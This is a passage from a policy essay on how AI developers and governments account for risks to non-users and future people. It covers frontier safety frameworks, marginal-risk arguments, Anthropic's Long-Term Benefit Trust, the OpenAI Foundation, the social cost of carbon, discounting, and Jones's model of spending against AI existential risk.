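How much risk is acceptable is a question of values as well as engineering, so it is a natural question to put to outsiders. In the SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues looked for any sign that companies do so. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more checked it for consistency.

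Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, or documented a process for setting it. Almost every company scored 0% on seeking public input or other outside guidance about its risk tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 10% for referring to good research and to information that companies share in industry forums.

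The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting one another's practices. That would not help with public input, where the highest score is 10%. A developer that wanted to consult outsiders about its risk tolerance would have to look beyond these frameworks for examples.

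The study is limited because it scored only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. Anthropic scored highest on reducing risk, but its August 2026 risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its use of bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The researchers also considered only the frameworks, so a public consultation that a company described elsewhere would not have raised its score. They recorded whether a commitment existed but could not judge its quality. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

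Frameworks change quickly. xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs during the study, and both lost points for weaker or vaguer commitments. xAI had promised outside testing of its safeguards, then said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, in which the company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Anthropic has since replaced that version, and version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what other companies do. The current text provides for feedback from outside experts on risk reports but gives the public no part in deciding how much risk to accept.

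These details matter legally because, as Stelling and colleagues note, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. The state therefore enforces a standard the company wrote, and a company with a vaguer framework has fewer specific commitments to violate.

### How marginal risk works

Anthropic dropped its promise on the grounds that the danger to the world depends on all developers together. Several companies use some form of this reasoning, in which they compare the world with a new model to the world without it.

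Suppose rivals' models already create a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone will cause a catastrophe with AI. A developer estimates that its new model would create the same risk if it were the only one in the world. But most people who would misuse it could use a rival's model instead, so releasing it raises the total only from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000. The marginal risk is the difference, 1 in 10,000. By this measure, the release looks ten times safer than if the developer considered its model alone.

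Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each written rules that take competitors' models into account. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that a rival's model already posed did not trigger it. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to consider marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding on a release, which the previous version had not. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached the same capability without equivalent protection.

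The argument for this reasoning is that a pause by one developer may not make anyone safer. Customers would move to companies with weaker safeguards, and those companies would set the pace of development. The developer that paused would lose money, influence and the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. If Anthropic is right, a non-user should prefer that a careful company keep competing.

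One argument against judging each model by its marginal risk is that small increases add up. If the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 and ten developers each release a model that adds 1 in 10,000, the risk doubles, though each developer can call its own share small. The marginal risks also need not add up to the total. Suppose two developers' models could each guide the same attacker to the same weapon, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he tries and succeeds. Each model's marginal risk is zero because he could use the other, even though withdrawing both would remove the danger. Non-users therefore face a 1 in 1,000 risk that appears in neither company's marginal figure.

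A lot therefore depends on whether rivals' risks are fixed. Anthropic's definition of marginal analysis refers to the risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems, but several companies or governments acting together might avoid risks that one company cannot. A developer's own releases can also raise the risks from rivals. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that rivals might train their models on the outputs of its own, learn from leaked ideas, or attract more investment because Anthropic has shown that AI can be profitable. It also argues that faster progress could reduce some risks, for example by preserving the lead of democracies over authoritarian states, and it does not claim to know which effect is larger. If a developer's releases greatly increase rivals' risks, subtracting those risks understates the developer's contribution, because the developer caused part of them.

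Companies do sometimes slow down unilaterally. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His example suggests that a developer can tolerate a short delay, but it is weak evidence about a pause of a year or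 more, which is what the argument for marginal risk concerns.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He instead proposes laws to slow development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants a pause as soon as possible to allow time for an international agreement. If negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed. They disagree mainly about how much rivals would change their behaviour, and estimates of marginal risk usually take that behaviour as given.

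Anthropic limits its own use of the marginal-risk argument in several ways, besides requiring approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. If it justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds while the industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic has also promised to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead but cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its competitors can make such a case and it has not matched them. It has made no firm promise to delay in the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless.

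Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, think on balance that it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. But GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That would raise the baseline against which every company next calculates its marginal risk.

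### Benefits and costs for "the world at large"

Anthropic has no fixed level of acceptable risk for deciding when to go ahead. Instead, it says it aims for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". On paper this is the most inclusive standard compared here, because it counts harm regardless of how many people die, where they are, or whether a single incident caused it. The 800 scattered deaths would count, and so would the loss of a long human future. But because the test adds up gains and losses across people, a release can pass even if most of the gains go to users and a few non-users lose everything.

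In applying the test in its February 2026 report, Anthropic first judged the risk from each of its priority dangers to be low. It ranks dangers by expected damage (the probability of each harm multiplied by its size), which it often estimates informally. It then described what it could do for the world as a leading developer, such as giving nonprofits discounts of 70–75%, making safety practices cheap enough for rivals to copy, and advising governments about the risks. It acknowledged that it might be speeding up the whole industry, but concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

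The report gives no total for either side, so a reader who disagrees cannot tell which estimate to dispute. Most of the listed benefits also depend on Anthropic remaining a leading company, so its commercial success counts in favour of continuing. Anthropic may well be right that a careful company at the frontier does some good, but its executives are poorly placed to judge how much. Anthropic expects this part of the assessment to matter more if the risks grow.

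One judgement in the report directly affected two groups of non-users: people who might die in an epidemic and patients waiting for a new drug. Anthropic considered extending its biological filters to cover more of the work that might lead to entirely new weapons. Wider filters would lower the risk of an engineered epidemic, but they would also block some legitimate research and could delay treatments. The company was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would justify those harms to society. Under its current policy, it plans to widen the filters for models that can replace scarce weapons experts. Both groups have a great deal at stake in how far the filters extend, and Anthropic's procedure relies on its own staff to weigh one group against the other.

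## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's executives decide how far its biological filters extend, but they answer to a board of directors. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who are outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic, have the right to elect most of that board. Part of the trustees' job is to make sure the company considers the people its models could affect.

### A stockholder with no money at stake

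Directors normally answer to stockholders, who can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which announced the Trust, argues that this arrangement works badly when a business does serious harm to outsiders. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain over their terms, but the general public has no contract with the company and so cannot demand compensation for the risks it bears. Non-users of a frontier model are in this position.

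Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The duty to people materially affected resembles the all-affected principle, except that it gives those people no influence. Only stockholders can vote directors out or sue them. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a stockholder with no financial interest in the company.

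In an ordinary trust, named beneficiaries can sue if the trustees neglect them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that it is a purpose trust, which has an aim instead of named beneficiaries. This suits future people quite well, because nobody can name them yet, but it also means that there is no beneficiary who can sue. The company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, but people who are merely exposed to the risk have no standing to do so.

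The trustees must also consider more than the interests of outsiders. They must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic balances stockholders' interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The representative Byskov and Hyams propose argues only for future people, whereas Anthropic's trustees have to do some of the weighing themselves. A trustee who thought a release too dangerous for non-users would still have to consider what investors would lose.

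### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though Anthropic has said they do so in consultation with the company.

By October 2026, Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the only one of the original five trustees still serving. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. One seat was empty.

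Shah's work in global health probably gives him some knowledge of people who may never use an AI model but would suffer badly in an epidemic. Still, four people with careers in American institutions are a narrow sample of humanity. None of them is an AI safety researcher by background, whereas the original group included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's securities filing, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

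Quartz (2026) reports that trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and are paid only for their time and service. They therefore don't profit from an early launch, as an executive with a large shareholding may. They can still have an incentive to please the company if they might later work there. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, but a rule against joining the company for some years after leaving the trust would make trustees' independence more credible.

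### Electing the board

The trust's power comes from its Class T shares, which pay nothing and carry no vote on ordinary stockholder business but let it elect and remove certain directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, states that these directors will hold a majority of the authorised board seats.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October the trust was entitled to elect four of the board's seven directors but lacked a majority of votes, because one of its seats had been empty since a resignation in May. Holders of common stock had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock had elected one director. This left three directors on each side, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the empty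 seat.

Anthropic expects the trust to stay out of everyday business and deal with long-range matters, such as whether the company's leaders have good reason to test carefully for catastrophic risks when skipping the tests could get them to market first. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. According to loops, the trust had elected both.

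In most cases, though, the trustees cannot forbid a release. If they objected to one, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. This could change the company's direction over a year, but it is a slow way to stop an imminent launch. The trust receives advance notice of certain drastic steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives the trustees time to act through the board.

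### Who can change the trust

The founding announcement set out three ways to amend the trust. The trustees can agree on a change with the board or with the other stockholders, or a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a failsafe for an experiment that might go wrong, and designed the required supermajority to rise as the trust gained power. The announcement gave no percentages, and the trust agreement was still private when loops wrote in October 2026.

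The share structure in the 2026 filing changes who would control such a vote. Just before the public offering closes, Anthropic will issue one Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Other employees will receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few specified matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

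If he is right, outside investors who want faster profits will find it hard to remove the trust on their own, but the people running the company, whom the trust is meant to check, could remove it with their staff's support. Requiring that support offers some protection because many employees may care about safety, although those with shares would also gain from a higher share price.

The trust is meant to outlast Anthropic's founders, and Mowshowitz expects it to run the company once enough of them have left. If the Class T shares passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow provisions about the public benefit purpose, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. An arrangement designed to last is better suited to representing future people than a policy that changes every few months, although future people could not vote on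 amendments to it.

### What the trust does in risk assessment

The trust's strongest power over a release is its veto when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. However, Anthropic's policy leaves judgement calls about what the policy means to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves releases. The officer may therefore decide whether a release needs the trustees' consent.

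According to Anthropic's change log, version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect on 29 April 2026, gave the trust regular briefings and the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

The briefings cover model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses. They partly make up for the late arrival of the risk reports, because a trustee who hears that a test has gone badly can ask questions before the model is released.

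The trust can request a review of the whole report or of certain sections, and the review can be public or private. Anthropic picks reviewers who know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead and who have no financial interest in the company. The trustees can turn down a candidate, but the policy gives them no right to nominate one. Reviewers see the report with almost nothing blacked out. They assess its reasoning and recommend ways to reduce the risk.

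The trustees can also declare, on their own judgement alone, that the public version of a report omits too much for an outside researcher to assess it properly. If the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, that declaration makes an external review compulsory.

A review can last 37 days, because reviewers may receive the report a week after the trust does and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, only 69 days after Fable 5.1, according to its *Announcements*. A review that began when Fable 5.1 came out could have taken more than half the time between the two releases.

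The trust has used its power to elect directors and choose new trustees. It also contributes a closing commentary to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's annual account of progress towards its mission. However, Anthropic's policy, its log of changes and its announcements of new trustees include no case in which the trust requested a review, rejected a reviewer or blocked a risk report. The trustees may have asked for a private review or changed a plan by raising doubts in a briefing, but non-users have no public example from which to judge how the trust would behave in a serious dispute with the company.

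### Can the trustees speak for humanity?

When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". That description is easier to defend than a claim to represent humanity, because nobody outside the arrangement, in the United States or abroad, can elect or dismiss the trustees, even if they approve a reckless release.

The world's 8 billion people can't realistically elect a guardian, but an unelected one can still do useful work. Under Byskov and Hyams's test of expected approval, non-users and future people might well accept a guardian who holds no shares and hears about dangers early. They would probably also want to know what that guardian had done for them, but most of the trust's work on risk is private.

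The trustees' dependence on Anthropic for information is just as serious. The staff who test the models and write the risk reports also brief the trustees. Under the policy, the board receives quarterly updates on employees' reports of possible violations, but there is no similar provision for the trust. Trustees may still hear about a problem if the directors they elected pass it on. Briefings can also leave out failures like Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its use of bioweapon filters, because staff cannot report a lapse they have not noticed.

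An external review would help, provided the trustees know when to ask for one. They could judge this better if they had their own technical staff, who could examine test results without going through the company's managers. It would also help to let an outside body, perhaps one that works on public health in poor countries, nominate a trustee. More simply, loops asks Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement, so that outsiders could at least see who can remove the trustees and how many votes it takes to override them.

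### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI chose a different design when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business and held about 26% of its shares at the time. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the Foundation's safety and security committee can require new safeguards or halt a release. Anthropic's trust has no such general power to stop a model. Because the attorney general is elected, Delaware's voters also have an indirect way to hold OpenAI to its promises.

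The Foundation is less separate from OpenAI than Anthropic's trust is from Anthropic. Its shareholding gives it a financial interest in OpenAI's success, even if it spends the proceeds on good causes. Nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board, according to Fortune (2026). A critic interviewed by Fortune argues that Sam Altman, the chief executive, selected the current board and that its directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023.

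In November of that year, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, then reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The directors had the legal right to remove him but could not keep the company together without him. Anthropic's trustees could face the same difficulty, since their power to replace the board would be of little use in a crisis if employees and investors were ready to follow the chief executive elsewhere.

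## The social cost of carbon

A government can include the losses of non-users and future people in a calculation that officials repeat for every decision, rather than rely on trustees to notice a danger and choose to act. The best-developed example is the social cost of carbon, the money value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. US officials have used it regularly since 2008. Their main estimates have ranged from about $1 to $190 a tonne, mostly because successive governments disagreed about how much foreigners and future people should count.

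### From a tonne of gas to a sum of money

Economists begin with a projection of population, income and emissions, which in the US estimates runs to 2300. They run it through a climate model twice, adding a little extra carbon dioxide in one year of the second run, which makes that run slightly warmer. They then estimate what the extra warming costs in each later year through poorer harvests, illness, flooding and other harms, minus any gains such as lower heating bills. Finally, they convert these yearly damages into a single present value.

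The social cost of carbon counts harm to both a farmer in Bangladesh and a child born in 2150, so an official only has to multiply it by the change in emissions to include them. GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how the Department of Energy assessed a 2014 efficiency rule for walk-in coolers and freezers. The department multiplied each year's expected cut in emissions by the damage per tonne for that year, then converted the results to present values.

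The social cost of carbon counts any damage that modellers cannot estimate as zero, so it represents people only as well as the models do. Even recent US estimates omit most of the harm from extreme weather. The figure also undercounts harm to poor people, as any measure in money does, so Germany gives more weight to losses in poorer regions.

### Discounting

Economists convert each year's damage to a present value with a discount rate:

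present value = D / (1 + r)^t

Here D is the damage, r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the damage occurs. For $1 trillion of damage in 100 years, the present value is about $138 billion at 2%, $52 billion at 3% and $1.2 billion at 7%. A government using the 7% rate would refuse to spend $2 billion today to prevent the loss.

Many economists build the rate from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

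r = ρ + g × η

The symbol ρ (rho) is pure time preference, the yearly reduction in the weight given to people's well-being simply because it comes later. The symbol g is growth in consumption per person, and η (eta) measures aversion to inequality, or how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much.

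The formula therefore contains two reasons to discount. The first is that future people will probably be richer, so a given loss will hurt them less. By the same reasoning, a given loss today matters more if it falls on a poor person than on a rich one. The second is that future people live later, which is much harder to defend to them. If ρ is 1.5%, the well-being of someone living a century from now counts less than a quarter as much as ours.

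A catastrophe could reverse the first reason for discounting by making future people poorer than us. If consumption fell by 1% a year for a century, with ρ at 1% and η at 2, the discount rate would be minus 1%. The $1 trillion loss would then have a present value of about $2.7 trillion, because it would fall on much poorer people. Applying a discount rate based on steady growth to a disaster that ends growth therefore understates the damage.

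### Stern against Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these values followed a review of climate economics that Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006. Stern set ρ at 0.1%, to allow only for the chance that humanity would not survive to suffer the damage. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3%, his discount rate was 1.4%. The American economist William Nordhaus used 1.5% for ρ and 2 for η, which gives a rate of 5.5% if growth is 2%. The $1 trillion loss is worth about $249 billion today at Stern's rate and $4.7 billion at Nordhaus's.

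Stern considered it wrong to give people less weight because of when they are born. Nordhaus replied that the discount rate should match the returns people actually earn on their savings. If other investments return 5.5%, a government that accepts 1.4% on climate policy leaves its descendants poorer than if it had invested the money elsewhere. He also calculated that Stern's values could justify giving up more than half of one year's consumption today to prevent a loss of 0.1% of each year's consumption from 2200 onward, which he considered absurd.

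Nordhaus's point about investment holds if somebody invests the money and later generations pass it on. If the present generation spends it instead, people in 2100 get neither the safer climate nor the compensation. Market returns also mainly reflect how living people trade off their own present and future, so they are little evidence of what those people owe to others.

Pure time preference explains only part of the gap between the two. If Nordhaus had kept his other values but used Stern's ρ, his rate would have been 4.1% and the present value $18 billion. The rest comes from their different assumptions about how rich future people would be and how much less a dollar would matter to those people.

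The effect of ρ can still be large. According to GAO, Germany's main estimate for emissions in 2016 was $218 a tonne, with ρ at 1%, but its estimate with ρ at zero was $776.

### The US figure from 2008 to 2023

In 2008 a federal appeals court sent back a fuel economy rule because the government had put no value on lower carbon emissions. The judges wrote that the value was "certainly not zero". Agencies then began making their own estimates, which ranged from $0 to $159, and in 2009 the Obama administration set up a working group to agree on shared estimates. The group averaged the results of three models at discount rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5%, and counted damage anywhere in the world.

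President Trump disbanded the group in 2017. His administration kept the same models but counted only damage inside the United States. It used discount rates of 3% and 7%, taken from the government's general guidance on regulation. The lower rate reflected the return on government bonds, and the higher rate reflected the return on private capital. The estimates ranged from $1 to $7, as Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024) reports.

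President Biden revived the working group in 2021, and it brought back the old estimates, adjusted for inflation, as an interim measure. The central estimate was $51. In December 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its own estimate of $190, using newer models and a central discount rate of 2%.

| Estimate | Damage counted | Discount rate | Per tonne emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
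| Working group (Obama-era, reissued 2021) | Worldwide | 5%, 3%, 2.5% | $14, $51, $76 |
| First Trump administration | United States only | 7%, 3% | about $1, $7 |
| EPA (2023) | Worldwide | 2.5%, 2%, 1.5% | $120, $190, $340 |

### Foreigners or the discount rate?

GAO compared the Obama and Trump administrations' estimates in 2018 dollars. At a 3% discount rate, the estimate was $50 counting worldwide damage and $7 counting only domestic damage, so excluding damage to other countries cut it about sevenfold. Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% cut the domestic estimate from $7 to about $1, roughly another sevenfold, though rounding makes that ratio imprecise. The two changes contributed about equally to the overall fiftyfold reduction.

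This difference was large enough to change decisions. A rule that costs $20 for each tonne of emissions it prevents is worth adopting if the social cost of carbon is $50 a tonne, but not if it is $7.

Both figures cover the whole world, so the rise from $51 to $190 had other causes. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2.5% raises the working group's figure from $51 to $76. At 2.5%, the EPA's newer models give $120, and at 2% they give $190. The lower discount rate therefore multiplied the figure by about 2.4, and the new models multiplied it by about 1.6.

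This split is approximate because the EPA's rates are starting points that decline over time. They decline because future interest rates are uncertain. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The $1 trillion loss in 100 years is worth $370 billion in the first case and $8 billion in the second, an average of $189 billion. A constant rate of 1.7%, well below the 3% midpoint, gives the same result. The further away the loss, the closer this equivalent rate is to the lower of the two.

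Part of the case for lower discount rates came from government bond returns. The 3% rate dated from 2003, when these returns had averaged 3.1% a year after inflation over three decades. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases' *Technical Support Document* (2021) repeated the calculation for 1991 to 2020 and found an average of 2.0%. Future people thus counted for more in the social cost of carbon partly because investors had accepted lower returns, without anyone changing their mind about what we owe to later generations.

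The working group defended counting harm to foreigners mainly by appealing to American interests. It pointed to the 9 million US citizens living abroad, to trade and investment, and to the risk that climate damage abroad would lead to conflict and migration. It also expected other countries to do more if the United States counted the harm it did to them, and cited an estimate that they had pledged to cut more than six tonnes of emissions under the Paris climate agreement for every tonne the United States pledged.

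These arguments suit an agency that answers to American voters, but they make the protection of foreigners conditional. A government that doubts other countries will reciprocate can leave most foreigners out of the total. Canadian and German officials told GAO that if every country did so, each would ignore the damage its emissions cause abroad, and much of the world's damage would go uncounted.

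### Withdrawal since 2025

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump issued an order that again disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. Some members of Congress doubted that the method followed federal guidance, while others thought the estimates were out of date and too low, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025).

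*Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) states that the government no longer maintains a uniform estimate of the social cost of carbon. Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law plainly requires, to limit themselves to domestic effects unless they have to look further, and not to convert the damage into money. He expected exceptions to be "few to none". He reasoned that uncertainties about matters such as future growth and the right discount rate are so great that a dollar figure would mislead the public.

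Estimates of climate damage are uncertain, but an analysis that leaves it out while putting dollar values on everything else in effect values it at zero. The EPA did this in February 2026, when it repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It estimated that Americans would be up to $1 trillion better off over 25 years, with no climate costs in the total. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, a study by the US research institute Resources for the Future, estimates that repealing the standards for cars and other light vehicles will instead cost society at least $700 billion by 2050. Climate damage explains only part of the gap, because the study also counts fuel savings differently.

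The EPA argued that the repeal would change global temperature too little to matter given the uncertainty. This argument has the same weakness as AI developers' arguments from marginal risk, because small additions accumulate.

The federal government had not restored the calculation by autumn. In September 2026 the EPA also repealed its carbon standards for power plants. Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026) report in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet* that their organisation, the environmental group NRDC, has sued to stop the repeal.

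No statute fixed the method, so each president could change it by executive order. The estimates influenced dozens of federal regulations while they were in use. In 2020, three years after the first withdrawal, GAO identified nine US states that still called for using the older federal estimates, and Canada had adopted some of those estimates. Other governments can easily copy a published method, which gives it some protection if the government that created it abandons it.

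### Weitzman and the worst cases

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, argued in 2009 that this kind of calculation can break down for catastrophes. An expected cost is a sensible guide only if, as outcomes get worse, their probability falls faster than their harm grows. He argued that we have too little evidence about extreme warming to assume this.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing $1 trillion, and each tenfold increase in the loss makes it one-twentieth as likely. The losses contribute $100 billion, $50 billion, $25 billion and so on to the expected cost, which never exceeds $200 billion. If each tenfold increase instead makes the loss one-fifth as likely, the contributions double, from $100 billion to $200 billion, $400 billion and so on. The expected cost then has no limit, and almost all of it comes from outcomes that nobody has observed.

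In Weitzman's version, consumption could fall towards zero, where each further loss matters more and more. An analyst can make the total expected loss finite by limiting how bad the worst case can be. But the answer then depends mostly on that limit, which represents the value placed on the end of civilisation, and much less on the climate science or the discount rate.

Nordhaus objected that Weitzman's result holds only under special assumptions about how probabilities fall and losses grow. He also pointed out that people do not give up nearly everything to avoid tiny risks of disaster, such as an asteroid strike. Weitzman did not conclude that governments should spend without limit. The practical lesson is to distrust a precise total and examine the assumptions about the worst cases first.

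France and the United Kingdom had already chosen a method that depends less on such totals. They set a target for emissions and then calculate the cost of the last tonne they must cut to reach it. French and British officials told GAO that models of climate damage could not properly account for irreversible or catastrophic harm. France's figure was $103 a tonne in 2020, rising to $916 in 2050. An AI regulator could similarly set a maximum probability of catastrophe and estimate what it would cost developers to stay below it. The regulator would not have to put a price on extinction, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

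### Jones on spending against AI risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, applies cost-benefit analysis to extinction caused by AI. Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies spend to prevent one expected death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per head (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5–10% of national income a year could be reasonable, provided the spending works.

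His model has a single typical person who divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. A one-off risk of extinction, δ(x), comes at the end of a period of about ten years, and it falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u(c) is the benefit from consuming now, V is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β discounts that value by about 1% a year. At the best level of spending, one more dollar for safety does as much good as one more dollar of consumption. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this means

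s / (1 − s) = E × δ × v

E is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, and v is the discounted value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Ten million dollars is about 180 years of consumption for an average American. With a 1% risk and a cautious E of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, so the person should spend about 1.8% of income.

Jones's full baseline gives a much higher figure, 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. It assumes that half of the 1% risk is avoidable and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The full ten years of spending would then reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. These assumptions make safety spending far more effective than the cautious calculation does, with an E of about 0.28. The assumption about effectiveness is the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody has measured how much risk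 a given amount of safety spending removes.

Jones therefore ran 10 million simulations in which the risk varied from 0% to 2% and the other main assumptions varied widely too. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

All these results count only people alive today. Jones then added one future generation as large as the present population, valuing each newborn's life at twice the value of a 40-year-old's remaining life.

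| | Living people only | With one future generation |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the baseline case | 15.8% of GDP | 29.5% of GDP |
| Average spending across simulations | 8.1% of GDP | 18.4% of GDP |
| Simulations where the best spending is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% |
| Simulations where it is at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% |

The value at stake roughly triples, but baseline spending rises by a factor of less than two because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. Including future people makes the most difference when the danger to living people is too small to justify action on its own. If the starting risk is 0.2% and everything else stays at the baseline, Jones's equations give spending of zero when only living people are counted and more than 10% of GDP when the extra generation is included.

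The discount rate matters much less here than it does for carbon. Raising the rate from 2% to 7% makes a loss 100 years away look about 120 times smaller, but a loss ten years away only 1.6 times smaller. The number of future people included matters more, as Weitzman's argument would suggest. Including one generation is a modest choice, and including everyone who might ever live would make the value at stake enormous.

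In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't use that larger total as a guide, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. A government can therefore do a great deal for future people without settling their moral status, as long as the catastrophes it works to prevent also threaten enough of its present citizens.

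### Putting a price on a release

Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer, so his results do not cover whether to release a particular model. He also assumes that the same person pays for safety and benefits from it, whereas a developer pays the full cost of a delay and suffers only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe. Jones acknowledges that AI companies' actions have huge effects on others, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

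A developer could also use his value of life in its severity scale. In the earlier example of a release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1 billion people, the million expected deaths come to $10 trillion at $10 million each. Counting only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population, would reduce the figure to around $400 billion. Assigning lower values to lives in poorer countries, as calculations based on willingness to pay usually do, would also reduce it. Anyone who publishes such a figure should therefore state whose deaths it includes and at what value, so that outsiders can recalculate it.

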